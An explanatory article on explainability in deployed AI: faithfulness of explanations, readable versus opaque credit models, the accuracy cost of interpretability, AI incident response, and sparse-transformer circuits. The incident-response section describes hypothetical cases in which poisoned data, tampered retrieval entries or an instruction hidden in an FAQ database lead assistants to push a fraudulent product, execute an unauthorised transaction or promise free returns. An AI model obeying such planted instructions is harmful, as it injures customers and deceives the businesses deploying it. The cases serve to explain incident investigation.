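# Explainability trade-offs in deployed AI, and the use of partial interpretation in incident response

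## What would it mean to explain a deployed AI system?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A model is the trained mathematical core of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a credit-scoring formula or a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and generates new text. An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output or has a tendency, and it may be true, partly true or false. Some models are simple enough for anyone to read, but most of those now in use are not, and even the organisations that built them cannot fully explain them. This becomes a practical problem when a system fails and someone has to find out why.

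The newspaper reporters 박 and 서 (2026), in *은행권 흔드는 금융비서의 ‘입’*, describe hypothetical failures that Korean banks are considering as they develop AI assistants. In one, a customer asks how large a mortgage the bank will grant, and the assistant overstates the limit. The customer relies on that figure and signs a contract for a house, but the bank lends far less and the customer loses the deposit. In a similar real case outside banking, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

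People want different explanations of such a failure. The customer mainly wants to know who bears the loss, and answering that may require little knowledge of how the system works. The tribunal did not need to know how Air Canada's chatbot composed its statements to reject the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for them. The bank's engineers need to know which part of the system produced the wrong figure and whether it will do so again. They also have to look for other customers who received a wrong answer. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that this duty may arise even where the chatbot had no authority to bind the organisation. The company that developed the language model most needs to know whether the fault lies in the model itself, since its other clients would then have the same fault. A regulator asks whether the bank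 met its obligations. In South Korea, guidelines that the Financial Services Commission issued in June 2026 hold banks to their statutory duty to explain products properly when they use AI, and 박 and 서 report that banks must still settle how to divide responsibility between an IT fault and a model error.

Jessica Newman found a similar spread of purposes when she compared documents from engineering, deployment and public policy for Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Engineers wanted to control and improve systems, deployers wanted to know when they could rely on them, and policymakers wanted protection against bias and compliance with rules. In practice, explanations served the engineers best. She cites a 2020 interview study of 20 organisations, in which most explanations stayed inside the organisation and technical staff used them as sanity checks. The interviews are old for this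 field, but the same difficulty arises in the mortgage case, where an explanation that satisfies the engineers may be useless to the customer.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason that sounds right but played no part in the prediction. The judge cannot detect the mismatch by reading the reason more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation.

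Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's computation.

Lia, a Romanian bank's AI assistant, called a customer an idiot during a conversation about banking services. Observator News' *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client "idiotule"* reports the bank's explanation that AI agents can, on rare occasions, reproduce language people expose them to. This is plausible, but the customer's last message before the insult only complained about wasting time, so the published exchange neither confirms the explanation nor rules it out. An experiment, such as replaying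 the whole conversation with the customer's wording changed, might settle the question.

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with what the model does. In an erasure test, a researcher deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. In forward simulation, people try to predict the output from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it doesn't match the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

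Full interpretability, the highest standard, requires an account that people can follow and that correctly predicts the system's behaviour on every input it may receive. A partial interpretation is a tested account of only part of a system's behaviour, internals or inputs. Suppose the bank's engineers repeat the mortgage question many times with one outdated document removed, and the wrong figure stops appearing. They have a partial interpretation, even though none of them knows how the model processes documents.

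### A credit rule and a neural network

Small models can meet the standard of full interpretability. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes a set of rules that an algorithm learned from the records of around 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. An applicant could qualify by general creditworthiness, or by a shortcut for people with low debt and no credit inquiries in the last two years. The rule below follows the same plan, with invented conditions and thresholds:

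1. Approve if the applicant has missed no payment in the last two years,
2. and has held credit accounts for four years or more on average,
3. and uses less than 50% of the credit available.
4. Approve also if the applicant uses less than 20% of the credit available and has made no credit application in the last two years.
5. Refuse everyone else.

An applicant might have missed a payment eight months ago, have accounts that are six years old on average, use 30% of the available credit and have made no recent application. The missed payment fails line 1 and the credit use fails line 4, so line 5 applies. The bank can state exactly what would have changed the result: a clean payment record, or credit use below 20%. A reduction to 25% would have made no difference. An auditor can also list every reason the rule allows, two for approval and five for refusal. Credit use of 50% or more is enough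 for refusal by itself. A missed payment or a short history is enough when combined with either credit use of 20% or more or a recent application. For the rules learned from the FICO data, the researchers counted nine reasons, two for approval and seven for refusal.

A model of this kind is inherently interpretable, meaning that a person can read the model itself. Scorecards are also inherently interpretable. In a FICO example from *FasterRisk* (2022), the lender adds a few points for each warning sign, such as an average account age of 60 months or less, and uses the total to look up the risk of default.

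A fully readable model is not necessarily a good one. The rules learned from the FICO data predict repayment incorrectly for 29% of applicants. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) also objects that very short rules leave out parts of the credit history that lenders normally weigh, and that they give a yes or no where a lender wants a degree of risk. A readable rule can also depend on an input that is hard to interpret. The *FasterRisk* scorecard uses a feature called ExternalRiskEstimate, which is itself much like a credit score. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* removed that feature because it made the explanations more opaque.

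Suppose the bank replaces the five lines with a neural network trained on the same records. The network passes the applicant's figures through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, and training sets the weights. The bank again refuses the applicant with the missed payment. It can print every number in the calculation, but it can't point to one line that explains the refusal, because the missed payment alters many intermediate values at once and the effect of each depends on everything else in the application. Nobody can list the possible reasons for refusal, or name one level of credit use at which the answer changes for everybody. The engineers can rerun the network with this applicant's credit use set to 25% and then to 19%, but what they learn about this applicant may not be true of the next.

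Such a network is an opaque model, which means that people cannot read its form directly and need another source of explanation. One option is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reviews the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP uses a calculation from cooperative game theory to divide the output among the input features. Both are forms of feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output.

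Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. The five-line rule provides both, because the same lines decide every application. With a neural network, the bank might establish that the missed payment weighed most heavily against this applicant and still know little about how the network treats missed payments in general. Several global methods work by computing a local explanation for every record and combining them, which Garouani and colleagues describe as slow and computationally demanding on large datasets.

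*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reader does not know which ones. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a formula based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the models do not explicitly use race.

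Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with inherently interpretable models, though researchers dispute whether such models must be less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. Some researchers had applied that label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more heavily than others, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Rudin's argument is strongest against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, and weaker against a narrow, tested finding, such as the result of rerunning one application at 19%.

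### The system around the model

A bank's customers always deal with a system that includes more than the model, and each part of it can produce the wrong mortgage figure in its own way.

| Part | What it does | How it could cause the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the text of the answer | It fills a gap with a plausible number |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions for every conversation | The instructions contain last year's lending limit |
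| Retrieval store | Holds documents that the system searches, adding what it finds to the model's input | The search returns the terms of a different loan |
| Conversation history | Carries earlier messages into the present answer | A figure from an earlier enquiry reappears |
| Tools | Let the model run other programs, such as a loan calculator | The calculator receives household income in place of the applicant's own |
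| Filters | Block or redirect risky inputs, answers and actions | A loan figure that should go to a human adviser slips through |
| Settings | Fix the model version and the amount of randomness in its choice of words | An update changes the answers, or the same question yields different figures on different days |

When a deployed AI system behaves oddly, the cause sometimes lies outside its model. In February 2026, shoppers reported that Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, had begun to talk about its mother. According to The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*, a company spokesperson's comments suggest that the remarks came from scripts people had written years earlier, not from the large language model Olive runs on. The comments also suggest that something resembling a birth date in the customer's message probably triggered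 the scripts. If so, studying the model's internals would not have revealed the cause. Olive also got prices wrong, which the article suggests was due to a different fault, a weak connection between the model and live price data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a harder, hypothetical case. A financial advice firm uses another company's assistant, which has a system prompt, a retrieval store, client histories and a tool that executes transactions after policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Several possible causes would look much the same to the client. An attacker may have corrupted the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Someone may have tampered with an entry in the retrieval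 store. The cause could also be a model update, a weakness in the checks on the transaction tool, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Repeating the failure in order to study it may not work either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the model's word choice can involve chance, that documents in the store change, and that the supplier may update the model or send requests to a different model without the firm's knowledge.

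### Incident response and the supply chain

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm, nearly does so, or breaches the limits set for it. Incident response means detecting, analysing and containing an incident, then recovering and learning from it. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) observes that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and that only later analysis points to the AI.

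The institute borrows four stages from computer security. In the mortgage case they would run roughly as follows:

- Preparation: before launch, the bank decides which records to keep, which answers need a human check and who may switch the assistant off.
- Detection and analysis: after a complaint, staff confirm that the figure was wrong, search for other affected customers and look for the part at fault.
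- Containment, eradication and recovery: the bank stops the assistant from quoting loan limits, removes the cause (an outdated document, perhaps) and restores the service once it has tested the repair.
- Post-incident work: the bank records what happened and changes its checks and procedures.

The institute attributes this scheme to the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but this is slightly inaccurate. That guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), presents the four-stage cycle as the model of the previous edition, from 2012. The cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and teams dealt with most of them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until the end to draw lessons, so the new edition arranges the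 work under six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It maps the old stages onto these functions and advises organisations to use whichever model suits them. The four stages remain a convenient way to follow a single incident from beginning to end.

More than one organisation usually takes part in the response. The developer trains the model. The deployer, here the bank, uses the AI system in its own work or services. An intermediary between them may fine-tune the model for a particular trade or build it into a product. The Japanese institute calls this intermediary the "provider", but EU law uses that word for whoever places the model or system on the market. One company can hold several of these roles. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with outside suppliers define who does what in an incident, what information passes between the parties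 and who has authority to act, for example by shutting down a service at once. The parties also differ in what they can inspect, since a deployer typically has the logs and prompts but not the model's weights and training data.

The institute illustrates the result with a hypothetical call centre. Company G supplies a language model, Company H fine-tunes it for customer support, and Company I deploys it with an FAQ database. The assistant starts telling customers that returns are free. The news spreads on social media, and return requests overwhelm the warehouse. Company G says the model was functioning normally, and Company H finds nothing unusual in its fine-tuning logs. Company I cannot establish the cause and suspends all use of AI. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the FAQ database, where neither supplier's check would have found it, so both suppliers could have been telling the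 truth.

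## Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

When a bank replaces a short credit rule with a neural network, it gives up a model its staff can read in the hope of better predictions. Many people in machine learning believe that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. Others, as Garouani and colleagues note, think this trade-off is uncommon in practice. If a readable model would have predicted repayment equally well, the bank has made later failures harder to investigate without improving its predictions.

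### The DARPA chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which included it in an August 2016 call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The chart plots the performance of various techniques against their explainability. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, is at the accurate but opaque end, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are at the explainable but less accurate end. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) reproduces the chart on its first page, and *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) includes an adapted version as a widely shared illustration of the trade-off.

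Rudin objects that the chart's axes have no units and that it isn't based on data, although it looks like the result of running several algorithms on one dataset. It isn't clear which algorithms would produce such a curve. She doubts that anyone would defend comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and attributing the difference in accuracy to interpretability. An experimenter can always create a trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls, but analysts don't build interpretable models that way.

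She also questions the idea of a fixed dataset. Analysts notice something odd in a model's results, correct the data and train again, and they can do this better with a model they can read. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team had free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s and the results of a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. The most accurate models at the end were small and used meaningful features. This is one project, described by a participant, but it shows how readability could raise accuracy.

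Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, which she defines as all the models whose accuracy comes within a chosen distance of the best. A finite dataset rarely singles out one model, and very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same tabular data, which suggests that the set is often large. If its members are also diverse, some of them probably lie close to a simple function, which would then belong to the set too. Rudin's hypothesis gives an analyst a reason to look for an accurate, readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset or that a search will find it.

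Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, well over half of the questionnaires will contain an error. The comparison shows that a score with more than 130 factors is not necessarily more accurate than three short rules. But it is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin believes that people could read it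 if its owner published it.

The 2018 competition for which FICO released its credit records is closer to the bank's choice. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin, whose team submitted a readable model instead, reports that the two approaches performed equally well on FICO's data. She suspects that published research exaggerates such differences, since journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, and researchers have little incentive to tune the older methods they compare with their own.

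In all these cases the input was a table whose columns were already meaningful. Rudin says her claim applies particularly to structured data with "naturally meaningful features". An obvious objection is that the simple models' accuracy depends heavily on this condition. Before an algorithm processes a credit record, somebody has condensed years of transactions into a column such as "payments missed in the last two years". A short formula can do well with such columns because people have already found the meaningful features, whereas an algorithm that starts from the pixels of a photograph has to find them itself.

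### The price of interpretability

The dispute becomes clearer with a definition. The price of interpretability is the error of the best readable model minus the error of the best model of any kind. Error here means the share of new cases that a model gets wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues write the same quantity as

R\*(H_I) − R\*(H),

where H is the set of all models under consideration, H_I is the subset that people judge to be readable, and R\* is the lowest error that any model in a set can achieve. They leave the judgement of what counts as readable to the people concerned, so the definition works for a bank that accepts only short rules and for one that accepts any scorecard. The price can't be negative, because every readable model also belongs to the full set. It can be zero.

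Fazelpour adds a tolerance for small differences in accuracy. If the bank regards any model within half a percentage point of the best as accurate enough, it faces a trade-off only when no readable model falls within that range. He considers it a mistake to assume, before checking, that requiring a readable model will reduce accuracy.

Any accuracy lost by making a model readable varies with how readable it has to be, and a single number can hide this. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats the trade-off as a curve. It measures complexity by the number of simple steps a person needs to build up the model, such as adding one question to a decision tree, and looks for the most accurate model at each level of complexity. A bank could then see, for example, that going from five questions to six removes many errors, while going from twenty to twenty-one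 removes almost none.

The bank can also use readable rules for some customers and an opaque model for the rest. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs an opaque model with a list of rules, with the most accurate rules first. In its credit evaluation example, one rule decides 40% of the cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2%. Two rules decide 70% of the cases and lower accuracy by 0.3%. Deciding every case by rules lowers accuracy by 2.8%, so most of the loss comes from the last 30% of applicants.

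### Why the amount of data matters

The price of interpretability compares the best models that exist, but a bank can use only the models it manages to train. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set the training algorithm chooses from. Estimation error is the rest, which arises because the algorithm sees only a sample of cases and may mistake chance patterns for real ones. The price of interpretability is the difference in approximation error alone.

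A demand for readability tends to push the two parts in opposite directions. The readable set is smaller, so its best model may be worse. But a smaller set also offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns, so the algorithm is likely to get closer to that best model. Learning theory provides an upper bound on the estimation error, which is proportional to

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m).

Here m is the number of training records, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that models in the set can label in every possible way. A more flexible set needs more records to reach the same bound, and using four times as many records halves the bound.

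Suppose the best readable credit model misclassifies 10% of applicants and the best opaque model misclassifies 8%, so requiring a readable model adds 2 percentage points of error. A bank trains both kinds, first on 1,000 records and later on 100,000. If estimation error shrinks at the same rate as the bound, the larger dataset reduces it to a tenth.

| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
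| Approximation error | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Estimation error with 1,000 records | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **Total error with 1,000 records** | **0.12** | **0.13** |
| Estimation error with 100,000 records | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| **Total error with 100,000 records** | **0.102** | **0.085** |

With 1,000 records, the readable model makes 1,200 mistakes per 10,000 applicants and the opaque model makes 1,300. With 100,000 records, the readable model makes 1,020 and the opaque model makes 850. Requiring a readable model raises the lowest achievable error rate by 0.02 regardless of the number of records, but on small data the readable model's lower estimation error more than makes up for this. With these numbers, the two models make equally many mistakes at about 2,250 records.

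Researchers who report a trade-off and researchers who report none may therefore both be right about their own data. A bank can't use the theory to determine whether its own data involves a trade-off, though, because the bound describes the worst case, and a particular opaque model may do much better. To find out, the bank has to train both kinds of model and compare them on records that weren't used to train either. Rudin proposes a rule that would produce such comparisons by requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to also report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

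Requiring a readable model can also increase computing time, because the algorithm has to find a model that is both good and simple. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from theoretical computer science, using rules of the form "approve if A, or B, or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Theorists have proved that, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, no efficient algorithm can always learn an accurate rule in this form. An efficient algorithm does exist if the bank accepts a long list of requirements instead, each saying that at least one of three conditions must hold. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the algorithm has to consider 64,000 possible requirements, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to read.

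Such proofs concern the hardest cases, and real datasets are often easier. In under a minute, CORELS found its three rules for the Broward County data and proved that no other rule list balanced accuracy and length better. Rudin concedes that readable models can take considerable effort to build, and expertise that many organisations lack. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time.

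### Comparisons on real tables

One of the largest recent studies of interpretable models can't show whether they give up accuracy, or how much, because it included no opaque model for comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets, tuning each method separately for each dataset. It tested nine methods for predicting a quantity on 137 datasets and seven for predicting a yes or no on the other 79, with four methods in both groups. Its conclusion that modern interpretable methods can be "competitive" in accuracy needs other evidence.

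The study does show that the choice of readable model matters. The explainable boosting machine was the most accurate method overall for predicting quantities. It learns a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, and adds up their values. A person can print and inspect every curve. Plain linear formulas ranked near the bottom, so a researcher who compares a neural network only with a linear formula may blame readability for a loss of accuracy that a better readable model would have avoided. For yes-or-no questions, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped.

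One study measured an "interpretability tax" on training time. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree, took about a hundred times as long as the standard method, which picks one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well. A bank that retrains its credit model once a quarter might hardly notice the delay.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that is missing from this benchmark. It uses answers to a 2022 US health survey from 442,067 people, 5.68% of whom said they had had a heart attack. The researchers trained or applied ten kinds of model to identify these people, including an explainable boosting machine, several opaque models built from many decision trees, and two foundation models for tables,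 which are large networks already trained on many other tables.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than to one who has not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430. CatBoost, the best of the tree-based models, reached 0.8439, and TabICL, the better of the two foundation models, reached 0.8440. Out of 10,000 such pairs of people, TabICL would rank about ten more correctly than the explainable boosting machine. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.005 as negligible. Even logistic regression, a decades-old method that uses a weighted sum of the features, reached 0.8405.

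The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. In an earlier round, the researchers included two more features, a chest scan and a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and every model scored about 0.89. Much published work on this survey reports the same figure. But these features largely result from heart disease that doctors have already found, so a model that uses them is of little help in screening. Removing them lowered each model's score by about 0.05, some fifty times the gap between the readable model and TabICL.

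With more than 265,000 people in the training data, estimation error should be small for all ten models. The near-tie therefore suggests that requiring an interpretable model barely reduces accuracy on this task, although a better opaque model than those tested might still exist. On another measure, which gives more weight to finding rare cases, the opaque models did slightly better, with CatBoost scoring 0.266 and TabICL 0.265, against 0.263 for the interpretable model. The data come from a single survey in one country, in which people reported their own heart attacks and those who had died of one could not take part.

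To score 88,413 people, the explainable boosting machine needed 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. TabICL is slow partly because it works from the whole set of training records whenever it makes predictions, which opaque models made of decision trees do not do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also ran it as published, without trying to speed it up. The gap therefore does not show that opaque models are slower in general. For a bank that wants the accuracy of a foundation model on a table like this one, though, the readable model also takes less computing time.

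*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) questions whether people understand readable models as well as the debate assumes. The study compared models in two areas of public policy. Participants tried to predict a model's output or name its most important feature, and said how well they felt they understood the model. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and opaque models could be as easy to understand as readable ones. Extra information about a model sometimes made people do worse. These findings concern what users understand, not whether an explanation is faithful. An investigator can still check a printed curve against the model's calculations, and a user's sense of understanding can't replace that check.

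### The pneumonia model

Accuracy on test records can also hide a dangerous fault. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, which startled the doctors.

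The pattern was real. Hospitals knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital using a model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The neural network was trained on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it contained.

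Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model from the same family as the explainable boosting machine. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which doctors could see and remove. The researchers found similar effects for a history of heart disease and for chest pain, which also bring patients faster and more intensive care. Their readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues cite the paper as early evidence that readable models can match opaque ones on clinical tables. Dziugaite and colleagues, however, quote it for the view that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

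A model that treats asthma as protective scores better on test records from the same hospitals, because those records contain the same pattern. Removing the asthma term may lower the measured accuracy and still make the model safer to use. Some of the accuracy that a readable model appears to lose may therefore come from patterns that nobody should rely on. Fazelpour makes the general point that giving up some accuracy in the model can lead to more accurate decisions once people use it.

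In the heart disease study, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women at the chosen screening threshold. XGBoost, an opaque model, had almost the same gap, so readability neither caused nor prevented the gap. In the readable model, however, the researchers could see that sex affected the score through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 percentage points. Editing these terms and adjusting each group's starting score reduced the gap to about one point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and didn't require a readable model, but editing had the advantage of leaving a record of exactly what had changed and how to undo it.

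### Images, audio and language

The near-ties in accuracy come from tabular data. A photograph or recording consists of thousands or millions of numbers that are meaningless individually, so a short rule about the brightness of one pixel would be readable but useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and she names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance.

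Rudin nevertheless argues that an image model can be partly readable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that she and colleagues developed to identify birds. During training, it selects small patches of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose the species. A person can see which patches counted and how much. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones the team built them from, although they are harder to train. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which patches matched but not why they scored as similar.

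Image models can contain faults much like the one about asthma. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. If the type of machine had been a column in a table, a doctor who saw it in a list of risk factors would have questioned it, but with images somebody has to suspect the problem and test for it.

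Language suits readable models even less. A customer can ask a bank's assistant about a mortgage in countless ways, and the assistant has to compose a reply, which no list of features and weights can do. The hand-written scripts in Woolworths' assistant Olive were readable, but a script can only answer messages its author foresaw. No inherently interpretable model comes close to a large language model in open-ended conversation. Weight-sparse transformers, experimental language models with most of their internal connections removed to make them easier to trace, are far less capable than the models companies deploy.

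A bank can still decide how much of the work to give to the opaque model. It could use a readable formula to calculate the customer's borrowing limit and have the assistant only pass the figure on. Staff could then check the calculation line by line after a complaint. The assistant might still misquote the figure or attach it to the wrong loan, and the bank has no readable model to replace that part of the system.

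## Why can large neural networks not be fully explained?

An assistant that answers open-ended questions needs a large neural network, because no readable model can do the job. To understand these networks, some researchers train new ones under constraints that keep them simple enough to trace, while others try to decode existing ones. Both groups have explained small pieces of behaviour and checked the explanations by experiment, but nobody has come close to fully explaining a deployed language model.

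### Training a network that people can trace

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token after another. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. In an ordinary transformer, also called a dense one, almost every weight is nonzero, so anyone tracing a neuron's output backwards soon has too many connections to follow.

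In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while removing most of these connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't distribute its computation across the network.

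The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a string or a set.

For each task, a pruning program looked for the circuit, the small set of connected parts that carries out the task. It deleted as many parts as it could while the rest still performed at a fixed level, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. It deleted a part by freezing its activation (the number it passes on) at its average value, so that the part no longer responded to the input. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit and keeping the rest of the model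 badly damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, which are neurons and similar small units, and 9 edges, each of which is a single weight. It works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron in that layer gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
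4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text grows, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to close too few brackets after a long list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list made the model close a simple list twice. These results are good evidence for the explanation because the predictions concerned inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, and the predictions held in the full, unpruned model.

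Researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. A bigger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because the wiring needed to deliver each weight separately takes up space. They consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

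They also had not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe this as difficult.

#### Doubts about the small circuits

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. There was no reason for the original model to learn the nonsense rule, so the program had probably created the behaviour by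 choosing which parts to delete. In another case, a node that responded to women's names in the pruned network responded to men's names in the full one.

Drori deleted parts by setting them to zero, while the OpenAI researchers froze them at their average value. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that it may also have made them less faithful. The criticism applies to the pruning program, not to sparse training. It also doesn't undermine the bracket predictions, which the OpenAI researchers confirmed without pruning.

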